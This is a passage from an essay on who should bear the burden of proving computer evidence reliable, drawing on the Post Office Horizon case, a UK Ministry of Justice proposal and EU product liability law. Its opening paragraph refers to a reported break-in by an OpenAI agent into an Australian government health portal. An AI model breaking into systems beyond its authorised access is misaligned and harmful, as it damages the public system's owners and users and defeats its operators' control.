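Services Australia also owed the public better security, although its failures don't excuse the break-in. It ran an ageing portal with a serious flaw, failed to notice the breach, and took about a day and a half to see an email about it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach.

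Different people were responsible for different things at different times. Blaming an individual engineer for the break-in would be hard to justify without evidence that she ignored a warning. OpenAI as a company can be held responsible for how it set up the agent and for the delay, and whoever decided to wait can be held responsible for that decision.

### Who should have to prove reliability?

In each of these cases, one side had much better access to the evidence than the other. This is the main argument for making the institution that relies on a system prove that the system is reliable. Probable Futures, a group of academics who responded to the Ministry of Justice's call, want to shift the burden to the prosecution and the software's developers. They also want prosecutors to acknowledge that a system's errors can be evidence in the defendant's favour.

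Economics supports this too. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the costs of accidents should generally fall on whoever could have avoided the accidents most cheaply. The Post Office could have had Fujitsu examine a suspicious shortfall, while a subpostmaster would have had to hire an expert and then fight to get the data. If the Post Office loses its case whenever it can't support Horizon's figures, it has a reason to examine them before it accuses anyone.

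However, most computer records are accurate, and courts use many of them. The Ministry of Justice points out that computer evidence is common in driving offences, which courts handle in bulk. If the prosecution had to call a software engineer for every one, guilty drivers could escape conviction by raising doubts that would cost too much to answer. The ministry therefore proposes to exempt evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Breathalyser readings are an odd inclusion, because the device has to calculate them. Software vendors may also refuse to disclose methods they spent years developing.

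These are good reasons not to return to a rule like section 69 for every text message, but they don't justify presuming that complicated software is right. An institution that uses the same system thousands of times can have it tested independently, keep a record of known faults, and reuse this evidence in each case until the software or its use changes. A court can examine trade secrets in private. If the institution won't disclose its fault records, the court shouldn't accept its figures.

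European product law already does some of this. A directive the EU adopted in 2024 treats software as a product and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer fails to produce evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive covers injury and damaged property, so it might help the dead patient's family but not the refused loan applicant. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault, but the EU has withdrawn it, as Medsker and Virmani note.

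The person challenging a result should still have to say what she thinks is wrong with it. If a subpostmaster says that she counted the cash twice and that the shortfall appeared after the screen froze, the Post Office should have to produce the logs. She should not have to identify the bug. The same should hold for someone who says a welfare agency has counted income she never earned.

The burden also does not have to be the same for both sides of a criminal trial. A defendant might want to support her alibi with a program's estimate of where her phone was. If she had to pay for validation studies first, a rule meant to protect defendants would keep out her evidence. The prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and she does not have to prove her innocence, so the court can fairly require less validation for her program than for the prosecution's.
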